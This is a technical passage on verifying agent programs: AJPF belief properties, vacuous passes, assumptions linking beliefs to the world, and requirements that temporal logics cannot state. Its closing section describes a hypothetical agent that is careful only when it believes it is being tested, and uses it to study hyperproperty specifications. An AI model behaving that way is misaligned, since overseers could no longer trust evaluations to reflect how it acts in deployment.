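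The weaker formula may still catch a faulty program, because AJPF checks every run. In the table, the car's action at step 1 cannot depend on whether the agreement arrives at step 2. AJPF tries all combinations of incoming messages, so a program that can produce this run can also produce one with the same first two steps but no answer from the leader. If the car keeps its goal on that second run, the "if" part is true but the car has changed lane, so the instance fails and AJPF reports the fault.

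This argument holds only if the car has the goal from the first step and never drops it, and the leader may stay silent forever. If the engineer's model guaranteed that the leader eventually agrees, the "if" part would be false on every run, so a car that ignored the leader completely would pass.

A monitor cannot rely on a second run. It can report a violation of the weak-until formula as soon as the car changes lane too early, but it can never report a violation of the instance, because the agreement may still come. The instance is a liveness property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, even though it is used in place of a safety requirement.

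Kamali and colleagues also check that the car makes progress. The "if" part of their formula includes an assumption about the leader, itself a response formula, that whenever the car intends to send its request, it eventually believes that the leader has agreed. If this assumption holds, and the car has the goal and does not believe it has already changed lane, it must eventually change lane. If the leader refuses, for example because the platoon has reached its maximum length, the assumption fails and the formula does not require a lane change. The formula still requires one from a car that never intends to ask, because the assumption is then automatically true.

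### Checking beliefs and times separately

AJPF could not check the platoon's timing requirements and was too slow for the whole platoon, so Kamali and colleagues divided the work between two tools.

In AJPF, they ran the car's actual program together with two simple automata, one for messages from other vehicles and one for the car's response to its commands. This took about 12 hours. For Uppaal, they built a model of a leader and three following vehicles by hand, with clocks but without the agents' internal reasoning. Uppaal checked this model's properties in less than 3 seconds. One result was that a completed joining procedure takes between 50 and 90 seconds, given engineers' estimates for each manoeuvre. The two running times are for different tasks, so they don't show which tool is faster.

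The division works because none of the requirements nests time and belief. Writing ◇≤5 for "within five seconds", they allow

◇≤5 finish ∧ B started

but neither ◇≤5 B started nor B ◇≤5 finish. A requirement then splits into a part about beliefs, which AJPF checks for each car, and a part about time, which Uppaal checks for the platoon. Kamali and colleagues prove that the whole system meets both parts if each check succeeds. The proof relies on the automata in AJPF allowing at least every behaviour of the real surroundings. Any extra behaviour can cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation, because removing runs never breaks an LTL requirement.

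The engineer cannot use this method for a deadline on a belief, such as "within five seconds of the leader's withdrawal, the car no longer believes it may join". The verified program left out two procedures that a real platoon needs, one for coping with delayed messages and one for dissolving the platoon when the delay is too serious. With these included, AJPF had too many states to search to verify any property.

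### True because nothing happened

Suppose the small robot's sensor is dead. An obstacle appears at step 1 and stays, but the robot never believes it is there and never stops. The requirement □(B obstacle → ◇ stopped) is true on this run because its "if" part is false at every step. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Verification engineers usually call an "if" part that never comes true an antecedent failure.

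A vacuously true implication on a single run is normal. For example, a robot that works in an empty room all day should pass its obstacle requirement. The problem arises when the "if" part is false on *every* run, because a proof of the requirement then gives no information about what the robot does when it believes there is an obstacle.

An implication over beliefs can hold vacuously even when no sensor is dead. The program may have no plan or rule that ever adds the belief, or the model of the environment may never supply the reading. Two requirements can also conflict without contradicting each other. If one tells the robot what to do in a corridor and another forbids it to enter the corridor, every robot that obeys the second meets the first vacuously. An engineer can discover such a conflict before anyone has written the program.

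A wrong name in the "if" part can also make an implication true regardless of what the agent does. The printed formulas in the 2016 platooning paper give the car the goal platoon_m, but in the code excerpt the goal is called joining, and platoon_m is a belief that the car waits to receive from the leader. The difference may be only in the printing. But if the program never used platoon_m as a goal, every instance with that goal in its "if" part would be true whatever the car did, and AJPF would report success.

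### Looking for vacuous passes

When a requirement passes, the model checker usually returns no run for the engineer to inspect. In 1997 Beer and colleagues, who worked on hardware verification at IBM, described an automatic way to test whether a pass is vacuous. For an implication, the idea is to replace the "then" part with "false" and check again. The robot's requirement becomes

□(B obstacle → false)

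which is equivalent to □¬B obstacle. If the system satisfies this formula as well, the robot never has the belief on any run, and the original pass was vacuous. If the system violates it, the checker returns a run on which the robot does have the belief. The original requirement holds on every run, so on this run the robot also stops. The engineer gets an example of the requirement at work, which Beer and colleagues call an interesting witness.

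They reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such a pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The figure comes from one group's experience with hardware in the 1990s, so the rate for agent programs may differ, but it shows that vacuous passes were common even among specialists.

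Their method covered only a limited set of branching-time formulas. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi extended it to CTL* and to every part of a formula. The checker replaces one part at a time with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the system still passes, that part made no difference to the result. For □(B obstacle → ◇ stopped), this gives two tests:

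| Replacement | Resulting formula | On the small robot's original run |
|---|---|---|
| "stopped" becomes "false" | □¬B obstacle | false |
| "B obstacle" becomes "true" | □◇ stopped | **true** |

The first test reveals no problem, since the robot has the belief from step 2 on. The second test shows that the belief is irrelevant to the result, because the robot ends up stopped forever and so satisfies ◇ stopped at every step. A cleaning robot that parks once an hour satisfies the formula for the same reason. The formula sets no deadline, so the robot's next hourly stop counts as the response to any obstacle.

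Adding the deadline from the section on single runs removes the problem. With it, the formula □(B obstacle → (stopped ∨ X stopped ∨ XX stopped)) also holds on the original run, but if we replace the belief with "true", it fails at step 0, because the robot is still moving at steps 0, 1 and 2. So the belief affects whether the formula holds, though this doesn't prove that the robot stopped because of the belief.

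A precedence requirement such as ¬changes_lane W B agreed can also pass vacuously, even though it contains no arrow. Replacing B agreed with "false" gives □¬changes_lane. A car that never changes lane satisfies this, so the test would flag the pass as vacuous.

Such tests can flag behaviour that is intended, as the hourly parking may be. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, note that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check and that verification engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. They propose a narrower test for what they call temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to temporal formulas. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. In their experiments, detecting it and finding the reasons for it added almost no running time.

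### Can the belief occur at all?

An engineer whose tool has no vacuity test can add a companion check by hand. For the robot, the check is that B obstacle holds at some step of some run, written EF B obstacle in branching-time notation. Requiring ◇ B obstacle on every run would be too strong, because it would fail a robot that never meets an obstacle.

AJPF has no E, but the engineer can instead check □¬B obstacle, which should fail. The reported violation then contains a run on which the belief occurs. If AJPF finds no violation, the robot never has the belief at the points where the tool checks the formula, and any requirement that depends on the belief needs review. For the car, the same check on □¬Goal platoon_m would settle the doubt about the name.

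Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, used companion checks when they added a controller for lane changes to the platoon. They again required that any completed joining procedure take between 50 and 90 seconds. If the new controller had blocked every lane change, no car would ever have completed joining, and the requirement would have been vacuously true. They therefore also used Uppaal to check that a car completes joining in at least one run and completes leaving in at least one run.

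The choice of starting situation can serve the same purpose. Fernandes and colleagues placed obstacles on three sides of their taxi before the check, because that is their condition for an unavoidable collision. On an empty street, the taxi would never have had to choose an obstacle.

All these checks examine the program and the model around it. AJPF supplies the sensor readings itself, so in the model the robot will believe on some run that there is an obstacle, even if the sensor on the real machine is unplugged. To find that fault, the engineer can have a monitor count how often B obstacle becomes true in operation. If the count is still zero after a month in a crowded warehouse, the robot has met its requirement only vacuously, and the engineer should check the sensor.

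## From what the agent believes to what is true

Because AJPF supplies the sensor readings itself, a proof about an agent's beliefs covers the agent's decisions but not the results of those decisions. Dennis and colleagues deliberately limited their proofs in this way, and their study of a search-and-rescue robot shows what an engineer has to add to a proof about beliefs to establish facts about the world.

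### Why check choices and not effects

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give two main reasons. The first is that nobody has a precise model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what effect an action will have. A proof that a robot never causes harm is a proof about a model of the robot and its surroundings.

The second reason is to judge an agent somewhat as we judge a person. We say that people behave safely if they consider the information they have and competently choose the safest option they can see. People who write safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, and rarely examine this assumption further. An engineer can check it when the pilot is a program.

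This approach separates an agent that knowingly chooses a dangerous option from one that does so because its information is wrong. Fisher, Dennis and Webster want to rule out the first kind with a general rule: if an agent believes that achieving something will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends to achieve it. AJPF cannot check this rule directly because it allows only atomic facts after B, so Fisher, Dennis and Webster check more specific requirements.

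The reason is also practical, because the part of a system that makes high-level decisions is small compared with the rest and rarely uses exact sensor values. It might only receive an alert that a value has crossed a threshold. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said the intention is to keep this part as small as possible, since verifying a very large agent is likely to be infeasible.

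One of their examples is a satellite that should stay on a particular path. They can't prove □B on_path, because something may always knock the satellite off course. Instead, they divide the requirement in two:

- If the satellite leaves its path, it eventually recognizes this. This depends on the sensors and needs a separate argument.
- Once it recognizes this, it has the goal of returning. This depends on the agent's program, so AJPF can check it.

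Failed attempts at such proofs exposed real bugs. In one case, a satellite received new orders while recovering from a broken fuel line and tried to move to two places at once.

### The robot in the rubble

In the search-and-rescue study, an earthquake has destroyed some buildings and a robot is looking for survivors. The area is a grid of squares with at most one human in it, and the robot can detect the human only from the same square. The program has the goal of reaching a state in which the robot believes it can leave. It works roughly as follows:

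1. If the robot has no position yet, it picks an unchecked square and goes there.
2. If it sees no human and other squares are still unchecked, it records the present square as empty and goes to one of the others.
3. If it sees no human and no other square is unchecked, it records the present square as empty too. From its rules it then concludes that the whole area is empty, and it can leave.
4. If it sees a human, it records that it has found someone and sends the position to a second robot, which lifts rubble. It can then leave.

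The robot can come to believe that it sees a human only through its sensor. Each time the program requests sensor data during the check, the environment randomly supplies either "sees a human" or nothing, and AJPF explores both outcomes. Without these random sightings, AJPF would check only runs in which the robot never sees anyone. The model doesn't give the human a position, so a sighting can occur on any square.

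With this set-up, AJPF verified the following requirement:

□(B leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The property checked was that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. On a grid of 3 by 3 squares, the check generated 52 states and took 31 seconds. Each further square added five states, so a grid of 6 by 6 generated only 187 states, but the time rose to 14 minutes. Dennis and colleagues attribute the long running time to slow evaluation of the program's rules, including the rule for an empty area.

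The result holds for every pattern of sightings, including the one a dead camera would produce. A robot with a dead camera records every square as empty, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. It meets the requirement even if someone is in the rubble.

### Visiting every square

To get from beliefs to the actual human, Dennis and colleagues need a second property. If the robot never believes that it sees the human, it eventually believes, for each square, that it is there:

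□¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

The box covers only the "if" part, which is what "never" requires here. But when they write the formula out for all nine squares, they put the box around the whole implication and call the result "the actual property checked":

□(¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2)))

This version means that at *every* step at which the robot sees no human, each of the nine visits is happening now or still to come. The robot does not behave like this. Suppose it sees nobody at (0,0), moves to (0,1) and finds someone there. It stops searching and never visits (2,2), so the formula is false, because seeing nobody at (0,0) required that later visit. The formula also fails if the robot never finds anyone. The robot doesn't return to (0,0) after recording it as empty and moving on, so ◇B at(0,0) is false from then on.

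The preprint and the 2014 journal version both print this expansion. However, Dennis and colleagues report that AJPF verified the property on the 3 by 3 grid (13 states, 14 seconds). A working model checker would have rejected the expansion. When they later enter the property into a theorem prover, they put the box on the "if" part alone. The mistake is therefore almost certainly in the printed expansion, not in the check.

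The same article has the reverse problem in a formula about satellites. A leader program gives each satellite a position in a line, and it should never believe that it has given one satellite two positions at once. The printed formula is

□B position(ag1, left) → ¬(B position(ag1, middle) ∧ B position(ag1, right))

Here the box should go around the whole implication. As printed, the formula restricts the leader only if it believes at every step that satellite 1 is on the left, and even then only at step 0. (The ∧ should be ∨ too, because a satellite with the positions left and middle would pass.) A different convention for how far a box reaches can't explain the box's placement, because no single convention gives both this formula and the one about visiting every square their intended meanings.

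### From beliefs to a rescue

Dennis and colleagues now add three assumptions about the world:

| Assumption | Formula, partly in words |
|---|---|
| The sensors are correct | □(B human ↔ the robot and the human are in the same square) |
| Movement is correct | for every square, □(B at(x,y) ↔ the robot is at (x,y)) |
| The human stays still | for some square, □(the human is at (x,y)) |

The double arrow ↔ means "if and only if". From these assumptions and the property about visiting every square, it follows that the robot eventually finds the human, which means that the two are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human. There are two cases:

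- Suppose the robot believes at some step that it sees the human. The sensors are correct, so the two are in the same square at that step, and the robot has found the human.
- Suppose the robot never believes this. Then it eventually believes that it is on the human's square. Movement is correct, so it really is there, and the human is there too because the human never moves. The sensors are correct, so the robot believes it sees the human, which contradicts what we supposed. This case is therefore impossible.

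Dennis and colleagues also had a theorem prover, the Logics Workbench, confirm the result automatically for the 3 by 3 grid.

The proof uses all three assumptions. A grid with two squares, left and right, shows what happens without them. The robot starts on the left and the human is on the right.

| What goes wrong | Step 0 | Step 1 | What the robot then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | the robot sees nobody | the robot moves right and sees the human | it has found the human |
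| the sensor gives a false alarm | the robot "sees" a human on the left | the robot has stopped searching | it has found the human |
| the sensor misses the human | the robot sees nobody | the robot moves right and sees nobody | the area is empty |
| the wheels slip | the robot sees nobody | the robot is still on the left, believes it is on the right, and sees nobody | the area is empty |
| the human moves | the robot sees nobody | the robot moves right while the human moves left, and it sees nobody | the area is empty |

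In each of the last four rows, one assumption fails and the robot never finds the human. But both properties of the robot's beliefs are true in every row. The robot leaves only when it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If it never believes it sees a human, then for each square, it believes at some point that it is on that square.

The assumption about movement is too strong for this program. The program updates the robot's belief about its position before the move, so unless a step is long enough to include both the update and the move, the assumption is false on every run on which the robot moves. The theorem holds vacuously for those runs and gives no information about them. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that handling positions this way would be dangerous in practice, but do not mention this consequence for the theorem.

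A weaker assumption repairs the proof:

for every square, □(B at(x,y) → ◇(the robot is at (x,y)))

The robot may now form the belief early, as long as it does arrive. In the second case of the proof, the robot still reaches the human's square eventually, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

### Two robots and a message

When the searching robot finds someone, the lifting robot should come and free them. Write B_s for the searcher's beliefs and B_l for the lifter's. With the details of the messages left out, the argument has three parts:

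| Part | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The searcher reports what it finds | □(B_s found → ◇B_s sent) | AJPF, on the searcher alone |
| Messages arrive | □(B_s sent → ◇B_l received) | assumption |
| The lifter acts on a message | □(B_l received → ◇B_l free) | AJPF, on the lifter alone |

Together they imply □(B_s found → ◇B_l free). Whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, it believes then or later that it has sent a message. The lifter then eventually believes it has received the message and, after that, that the human is free.

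AJPF checked the searcher with 52 states and the lifter with 28, taking 25 seconds in total. When Dennis and colleagues checked the two robots together under the same assumption, AJPF needed 254 states and 78 seconds.

If the radio loses the message, the searcher leaves, the lifter never comes, and both robots still have the properties that AJPF verified. It is worse if the message arrives but the searcher is mistaken about which square it is on. The lifter then goes to the wrong square, moves some rubble and concludes that the human is free. All three parts of the argument are true on this run, and so is the conclusion, since it is only about the lifter's belief. Ruling this out requires the further assumption that the human is free whenever the lifter believes so.

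Dennis and colleagues also consider a more careful lifter, which keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. AJPF can no longer prove that this lifter eventually believes the human is free, because the sensors may never report this. They instead verify a weaker property: if the lifter believes there is a human at some position, it eventually either intends to free the human or believes that the human is free. They recover the stronger conclusion by assuming that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it eventually believes that the rubble is clear.

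### The misinformed agent

The obvious objection is that a misinformed agent can pass every belief property and still cause harm. Fisher, Dennis and Webster also verified a program for an unmanned aircraft against part of the UK's Rules of the Air. When two aircraft approach each other head-on and may collide, each must turn right. Their formula for this is

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

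Both sides of the implication are beliefs, so an aircraft satisfies the formula even if it fails to detect the other one. It also satisfies the formula if its rudder is jammed and it flies straight on while its program believes it is turning right.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that an agent can be wrong, but argue that a robot that misses a buried survivor is not incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. In their view, the correctness of such a system involves two separate analyses, one of whether the agent makes only correct choices given its beliefs, and one of how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their own work covers only the first.

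Dennis and colleagues add that modelling the whole world would still leave the assumptions in place, but deep inside an executable model, where users and perhaps even the modellers might not notice them. In the rescue theorem, they are part of the statement, so anyone can read and dispute them.

This is a good reply to someone who would prefer a proof of □¬bad in a detailed model of the world, since that proof would also fail to apply if the model were wrong. Writing the assumptions down also helps in practice, because the proof about the rescue robot fails until someone adds that the human stays still. But a theorem prover only exposes missing assumptions and does not detect one that is too strong, like the assumption about movement.

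The reply is less convincing when the agent's own program causes the false beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster call an agent "innocent" if the problem was that its beliefs weren't accurate enough. However, suppose a rescue robot recorded squares as empty without visiting them. It would satisfy the requirement about leaving, and its false beliefs would be the programmer's fault. We don't usually excuse a driver who hit someone because he wasn't looking. An engineer can detect this fault by checking a further requirement for each square, for example

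¬B empty(2,2) W B at(2,2)

which means that the robot does not believe the square is empty before it has believed that it is there.

AJPF's operator P, which refers to data that the environment supplies to the agent, can further reduce the gap between belief and truth. For example, □(P(human) → ◇B human) requires that whenever a sighting reaches the software, the agent eventually believes there is a human. The engineer must still assume that the sensor reports a sighting when there is a human, and must also examine software beyond the agent's own program to work out which data can arrive.

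Sometimes a separate proof covers the physical behaviour. For cars on a motorway, Loos and colleagues had already calculated a safe following distance and proved that cars keeping to it do not collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent and used AJPF to verify, in about seven minutes and 7,127 states, that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two proofs support the claim that the car will not hit the one in front, provided the system correctly calculates whether the distance is safe and the car responds as the earlier proof assumes.

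But the box in the sensor assumption requires sensors to be correct at every step, and no real sensor is. Dennis and colleagues would like theorems with percentages instead. Their example assumes a 98% success rate for both the sensors and the robot's actions, and concludes that in 97% of cases the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. As a step towards this, *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) exports agent programs from AJPF to Prism, a model checker that can calculate probabilities.

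Suppose the rescue robot takes one reading on each of the nine squares, and each reading independently has a 98% chance of being correct. If the human is on the first square it visits, the robot has a 98% chance of finding them. If the human is on the last square, the chance falls to 0.98⁹, or about 83%, because all nine readings have to be correct. A false alarm on any earlier square would end the search.

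## Requirements these logics cannot state

LTL cannot express a conclusion such as "in 97% of cases the agent never believes it is in a bad state", because an LTL formula is either true or false of a run and every run counts equally. LTL and CTL also cannot express other everyday requirements, because they have no clock, cannot count and cannot compare two runs. Logicians have built more expressive logics that can state such requirements. Model checking usually takes much longer with these logics, and for some of them no algorithm can do it at all.

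### A report at every second step

Suppose a robot must send a report at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may do as it likes at the steps between. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no LTL formula expresses a requirement of this kind. Two natural attempts are both too strict:

- report ∧ □(report → X¬report) ∧ □(¬report → X report) makes the robot alternate. A robot that reports at every step meets the requirement but breaks the formula.
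- report ∧ □(report → XX report) accepts that robot, but a single extra report at step 1 would oblige it to report at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on.

Wolper's proof uses runs on which the robot reports at every step but one:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| report, on run A | **true** | **true** | **true** | false | **true** | **true** |
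| report, on run B | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** | false | **true** |

Run A meets the requirement and run B breaks it, because only B has its gap at an even step. Wolper showed that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such runs whose gap comes after step n. So a formula with two of these operators is either true on both A and B or false on both. The same holds for a formula with a hundred if we move the gaps to steps 101 and 102.

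This is because X is the only operator that moves by a fixed number of steps. The value of X f depends on the value of f one step later, where the gap is one step nearer. But f also has one fewer X, so the gap is still far enough away. □f requires f to be true at every step. As long as the gap is more than n steps ahead, f has the same value at each step, so a few extra steps at the beginning make no difference. After those steps, the two runs are identical. The same argument works for "until". The proof also covers "every third step" and every longer interval.

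Kamp's doctoral thesis of 1968 gives an exact measure of what such a logic can express. He compared temporal logic with first-order logic over the steps of a run, whose formulas can mention all steps or some step, compare two steps to see which is earlier, and use what is true at each. For example, □(request → ◇ answer) becomes "for every step x with a request, there is a step y, not before x, with an answer". Kamp proved that a temporal logic with "until" is as expressive as this first-order logic. Knowing which of two steps is earlier does not tell us whether a step has an even number, so the requirement on reports is beyond both. (Other logicians had used Kamp's result to call LTL "expressively complete", which Wolper thought an ill-chosen term for computer science.)

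Deciding whether any run satisfies a given formula is much harder in the first-order notation than in LTL. For LTL the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, although every known method can take exponential time. For the first-order version the problem is non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ, bounds the time needed for a formula of length n.

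One way to extend LTL is to let a formula introduce a proposition of its own:

∃t (t ∧ □(t → X¬t) ∧ □(¬t → X t) ∧ □(t → report))

This means that we can mark every second step with t, starting at step 0, so that the robot reports at every marked step. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) uses the same trick to require that something eventually happens at an odd step. But this quantified logic is again non-elementary, as Wolper pointed out.

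He preferred to add operators defined by simple grammars. The grammar for our example generates only the infinite word abababab…, and the new operator is true of a run if the formula assigned to each letter is true at the matching step. Assigning "report" to a and "true" to b expresses the requirement. An engineer can define such an operator for any pattern that a regular expression can describe, and the extended logic is still PSPACE-complete. De Giacomo and Vardi's paper uses linear dynamic logic to apply regular expressions to finite runs.

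In practice, an even easier solution is for the engineer to add a variable, tick, to the model of the robot, make it alternate between true and false, and check □(tick → report) in ordinary LTL. Wolper's theorem limits what a formula can express without such a variable in the model.

Regular expressions, however, can't express a requirement that depends on an unbounded count, such as that a delivery robot's failures never outnumber its successes by more than some fixed margin. *The logic of temporal domination* (2023) adds an operator for comparing how often two things happen, and proves that a formula of this form has no equivalent in LTL. Wolper's operators can't express the requirement either, because they correspond to machines with finitely many states, which can't track a count that grows without limit.

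### Stopping within three seconds

If every step lasts one second, "the robot stops within three seconds of believing there is an obstacle" needs only one more X than the two-step deadline from the section on single runs:

□(B obstacle → (stopped ∨ X stopped ∨ XX stopped ∨ XXX stopped))

With a step of ten milliseconds, the list has 300 steps and, written out like this, contains 45,150 copies of X. Nesting the steps as stopped ∨ X(stopped ∨ X(…)) reduces the number of copies to 300.

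The expansion fails if steps have no fixed length. A step of a BDI agent may be a whole reasoning cycle, which can vary in length. Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that AJPF has no "next" operator, partly because the next step of such a program is not always clear. An engineer using AJPF therefore can't write even the one-second version.

Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans introduced, attaches a time interval to each operator. ◇[0,3] stopped is true at a moment if the robot is stopped at some moment between 0 and 3 time units later. The requirement becomes

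□(B obstacle → ◇[0,3] stopped)

How hard MTL is to check depends on how we model time. Alur and Henzinger showed that checking is EXPSPACE-complete if time passes in whole units, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the formula's length. Much of this growth comes from the notation, since the three digits of "300" stand for 300 uses of X.

If time is continuous and a run specifies what is true at every instant, checking MTL is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system and formula. This is because MTL can require exact delays, as in □(p → ◇=1 q), which means "every p is followed by q exactly one time unit later". Any number of events can occur within one time unit, so a formula can encode a computer's whole memory in one unit and require the next to contain a copy updated by one step of computation. An algorithm for checking MTL could then decide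 whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

In *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words*, Ouaknine and Worrell showed that exact delays do not cause undecidability if a run is a finite list of events with the times at which they occurred. Many researchers had believed that exact delays always do. On such runs, the formula guarantees that each p has its q, but it can't exclude an extra q with no p before it. The encoded computer therefore makes copying errors, and the question about halting becomes decidable, though the time needed grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. They also proved that checking is decidable for a class of safety requirements on infinite runs, including responses with a deadline.

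The requirement "within three seconds" doesn't need an exact delay. Alur, Feder and Henzinger studied the part of MTL that allows only intervals longer than a single point, and found that checking it is EXPSPACE-complete even in continuous time. An engineer who writes "exactly three seconds" where "between 2.9 and 3.1 seconds" would do may make the requirement harder to check for the sake of precision that no robot can deliver.

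Another timed logic stores the current time in a variable and allows arithmetic on it. The formula □x.(x ≡₂ 0 → p), from *A Decidable Timeout based Extension of Propositional Linear Temporal Logic* (2010), requires p at every even time. It is a version of Wolper's requirement that uses times instead of steps.

In signal temporal logic (STL), the logic that Siu and colleagues tested on people, the simplest claims compare a measured quantity with a limit, as in speed < 0.05, so one can calculate by how much a run passes or fails. The margin at one moment in this example is 0.05 minus the speed. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its interval and "always" takes the smallest. If the robot's speed at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds is 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.04 metres per second, then on these readings ◇[0,3](speed < 0.05) is true, but only by 0.01 metres per second. An engineer could not tell from a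 plain "true" how close the run came to failing. A margin calculated from one run applies only to that run, and exhaustive checks have the same difficulties with continuous time as in MTL.

The platooning study's two separate checks could not handle a deadline on a belief. MTL can also express this deadline, as □(withdrawn → ◇[0,5] ¬B agreed), but checking it requires a model with both clocks and beliefs.

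### Succeeding with probability 0.99

LTL, CTL and CTL* cannot express the requirement that a robot dock within two attempts with probability at least 0.99. Suppose two robots have the same two states, trying and docked, and the same transitions. Each attempt takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second. The first robot docks within two attempts with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and the second with probability 0.75, so only the first meets the requirement. But the two robots have exactly the same runs and branches, so they satisfy the same formulas in all three logics.

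Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces A and E with an operator for the probability of a set of runs. The probability of a finite beginning is the product of the probabilities of its transitions, and this fixes the probability of the sets of infinite runs that PCTL formulas describe. The requirement is

P≥0.99[◇≤2 docked]

where ≤2 limits the number of steps. If the agent also makes choices that have no probabilities, the usual definition requires the bound to hold whichever way it chooses.

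A property can hold with probability 1 and still fail on some possible future. Both robots satisfy P=1[◇ docked], since the chance of failing n times in a row shrinks towards zero as n grows. But AF docked is false for both, because a run on which every attempt fails is possible. For a robot that may keep trying, AF is too strict and EF is too weak, so the probabilistic version is often closest to what the engineer meant.

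For a finite model whose transitions all have probabilities, we can calculate the probability that a robot eventually docks by solving linear equations. Obtaining the transition probabilities is usually harder, because someone has to measure how often docking succeeds. If a calculated probability of 0.99 relies on a measured success rate of 0.9, its accuracy depends on that measurement.

When Dennis and colleagues export an agent program to Prism, AJPF explores the program once and records in each state which of the beliefs and goals in a formula are true. In one of their examples, a robot hands a table leg to a person and should let go only if the person is ready, which it has to judge from the person's gaze and hand position. Dennis and colleagues want to know how likely the robot is to drop the leg and how likely the leg is to end up on the table. The export is as slow as ordinary checking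 in AJPF, but afterwards the engineer can check many formulas on the same graph.

### Acting only when 90% sure

The requirement "The robot crosses the road only if it is at least 90% sure that the road is clear" is about the robot's own uncertainty, which an outside observer may not share. The belief operators described so far cannot express this requirement because they do not represent degrees of belief. Under the possible-worlds definition, a robot does not believe that the road is clear if it considers 99 worlds possible in which the road is clear and one in which it is blocked.

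*On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) uses a logic in which every world has a weight. The agent's degree of belief in p is the total weight of the worlds where p is true, divided by the total weight of all its worlds. A sensor reading multiplies each world's weight by the likelihood of that reading in that world. If B(clear) is the degree of belief in clear, the requirement is □(crosses → B(clear) ≥ 0.9). A belief program is a program whose tests can use these degrees, so the robot's code can itself make crossing depend on B(clear) ≥ 0.9.

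Their example is a robot looking for coffee along a line. The coffee is at position 2. The robot is at position 0 but thinks it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. When it tries to move one unit, it moves or stays put with equal probability and can't tell which. It believes its coffee sensor is perfect. These are its degrees of belief about its position:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
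|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| after one attempt to move | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| if the sensor then reports coffee | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| if the sensor then reports none | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

In reality the sensor gives a false alarm 10% of the time at position 1. The robot reaches position 1 with probability 0.5, so with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 it is certain after these two steps that it has found the coffee. This is always wrong, because the robot can't have got further than position 1. Degrees of belief can express doubt, but they can also be mistaken, like any other belief.

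Liu and Lakemeyer combine these degrees with PCTL. P≥0.05[◇≤2 B(at coffee) = 1] requires that the robot be certain within two steps with probability at least 0.05. This requirement holds if the robot starts at 0. In their full example the robot may also start further left, where it can't reach a place with false alarms in one move, so the program as a whole fails the requirement.

Checking belief programs is undecidable in general. A belief program can simulate a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between states at random as it reads letters. The program's actions correspond to the letters, and its degrees of belief correspond to the probabilities of the automaton's states. No algorithm can decide for every probabilistic automaton whether it accepts some word with at least a given probability, so none can decide the corresponding question for every belief program.

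The result holds even if the effects of actions never depend on the state. It also holds if the likelihoods never depend on the state, which rules out sensing, as long as the effects can depend on it in a limited way. Liu and Lakemeyer left open whether the result holds when neither depends on the state.

They also found that the problem is decidable when the formula limits the number of steps and has no P inside another P. The checker then needs to consider only action sequences up to that length, and it can sort the infinitely many possible starting situations into finitely many groups that behave alike. The general method therefore covers "within two steps the robot is certain", but not "the robot is eventually certain" or the rule about crossing the road, because "eventually" and □ set no limit on the number of steps. An engineer can check the crossing rule for the first thousand steps,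 or read the program and confirm that every command to cross comes directly after a test of B(clear).

### Acting the same in a test

Suppose an agent must act the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Here are three agents that differ in how carefully they work:

| | On the run where it believes it is being tested | On the run where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | careful | careful |
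| Agent 2 | careless | careless |
| Agent 3 | careful | careless |

Agents 1 and 2 meet the requirement and agent 3 breaks it. If an LTL formula expressed the requirement, all four runs of agents 1 and 2 would satisfy it. Both runs of agent 3 are among those four, so agent 3 would satisfy it too. More generally, if two systems meet an LTL requirement, so does a system that can produce all the runs of both. But combining two systems whose runs are consistent can produce a system whose runs are not, so LTL cannot express consistency between runs.

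CTL can handle the small table by listing the cases. The formula AG ¬careless ∨ AF careless is true of agents 1 and 2 and false of agent 3. But a real agent's behaviour is a long sequence of actions that depends on its task, and no finite list covers all the ways of being consistent. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, explain why the quantifiers of CTL* don't help. In a formula that begins AA, the second A introduces a new run and the rest of the formula refers only to that run, so the formula can't compare the two runs.

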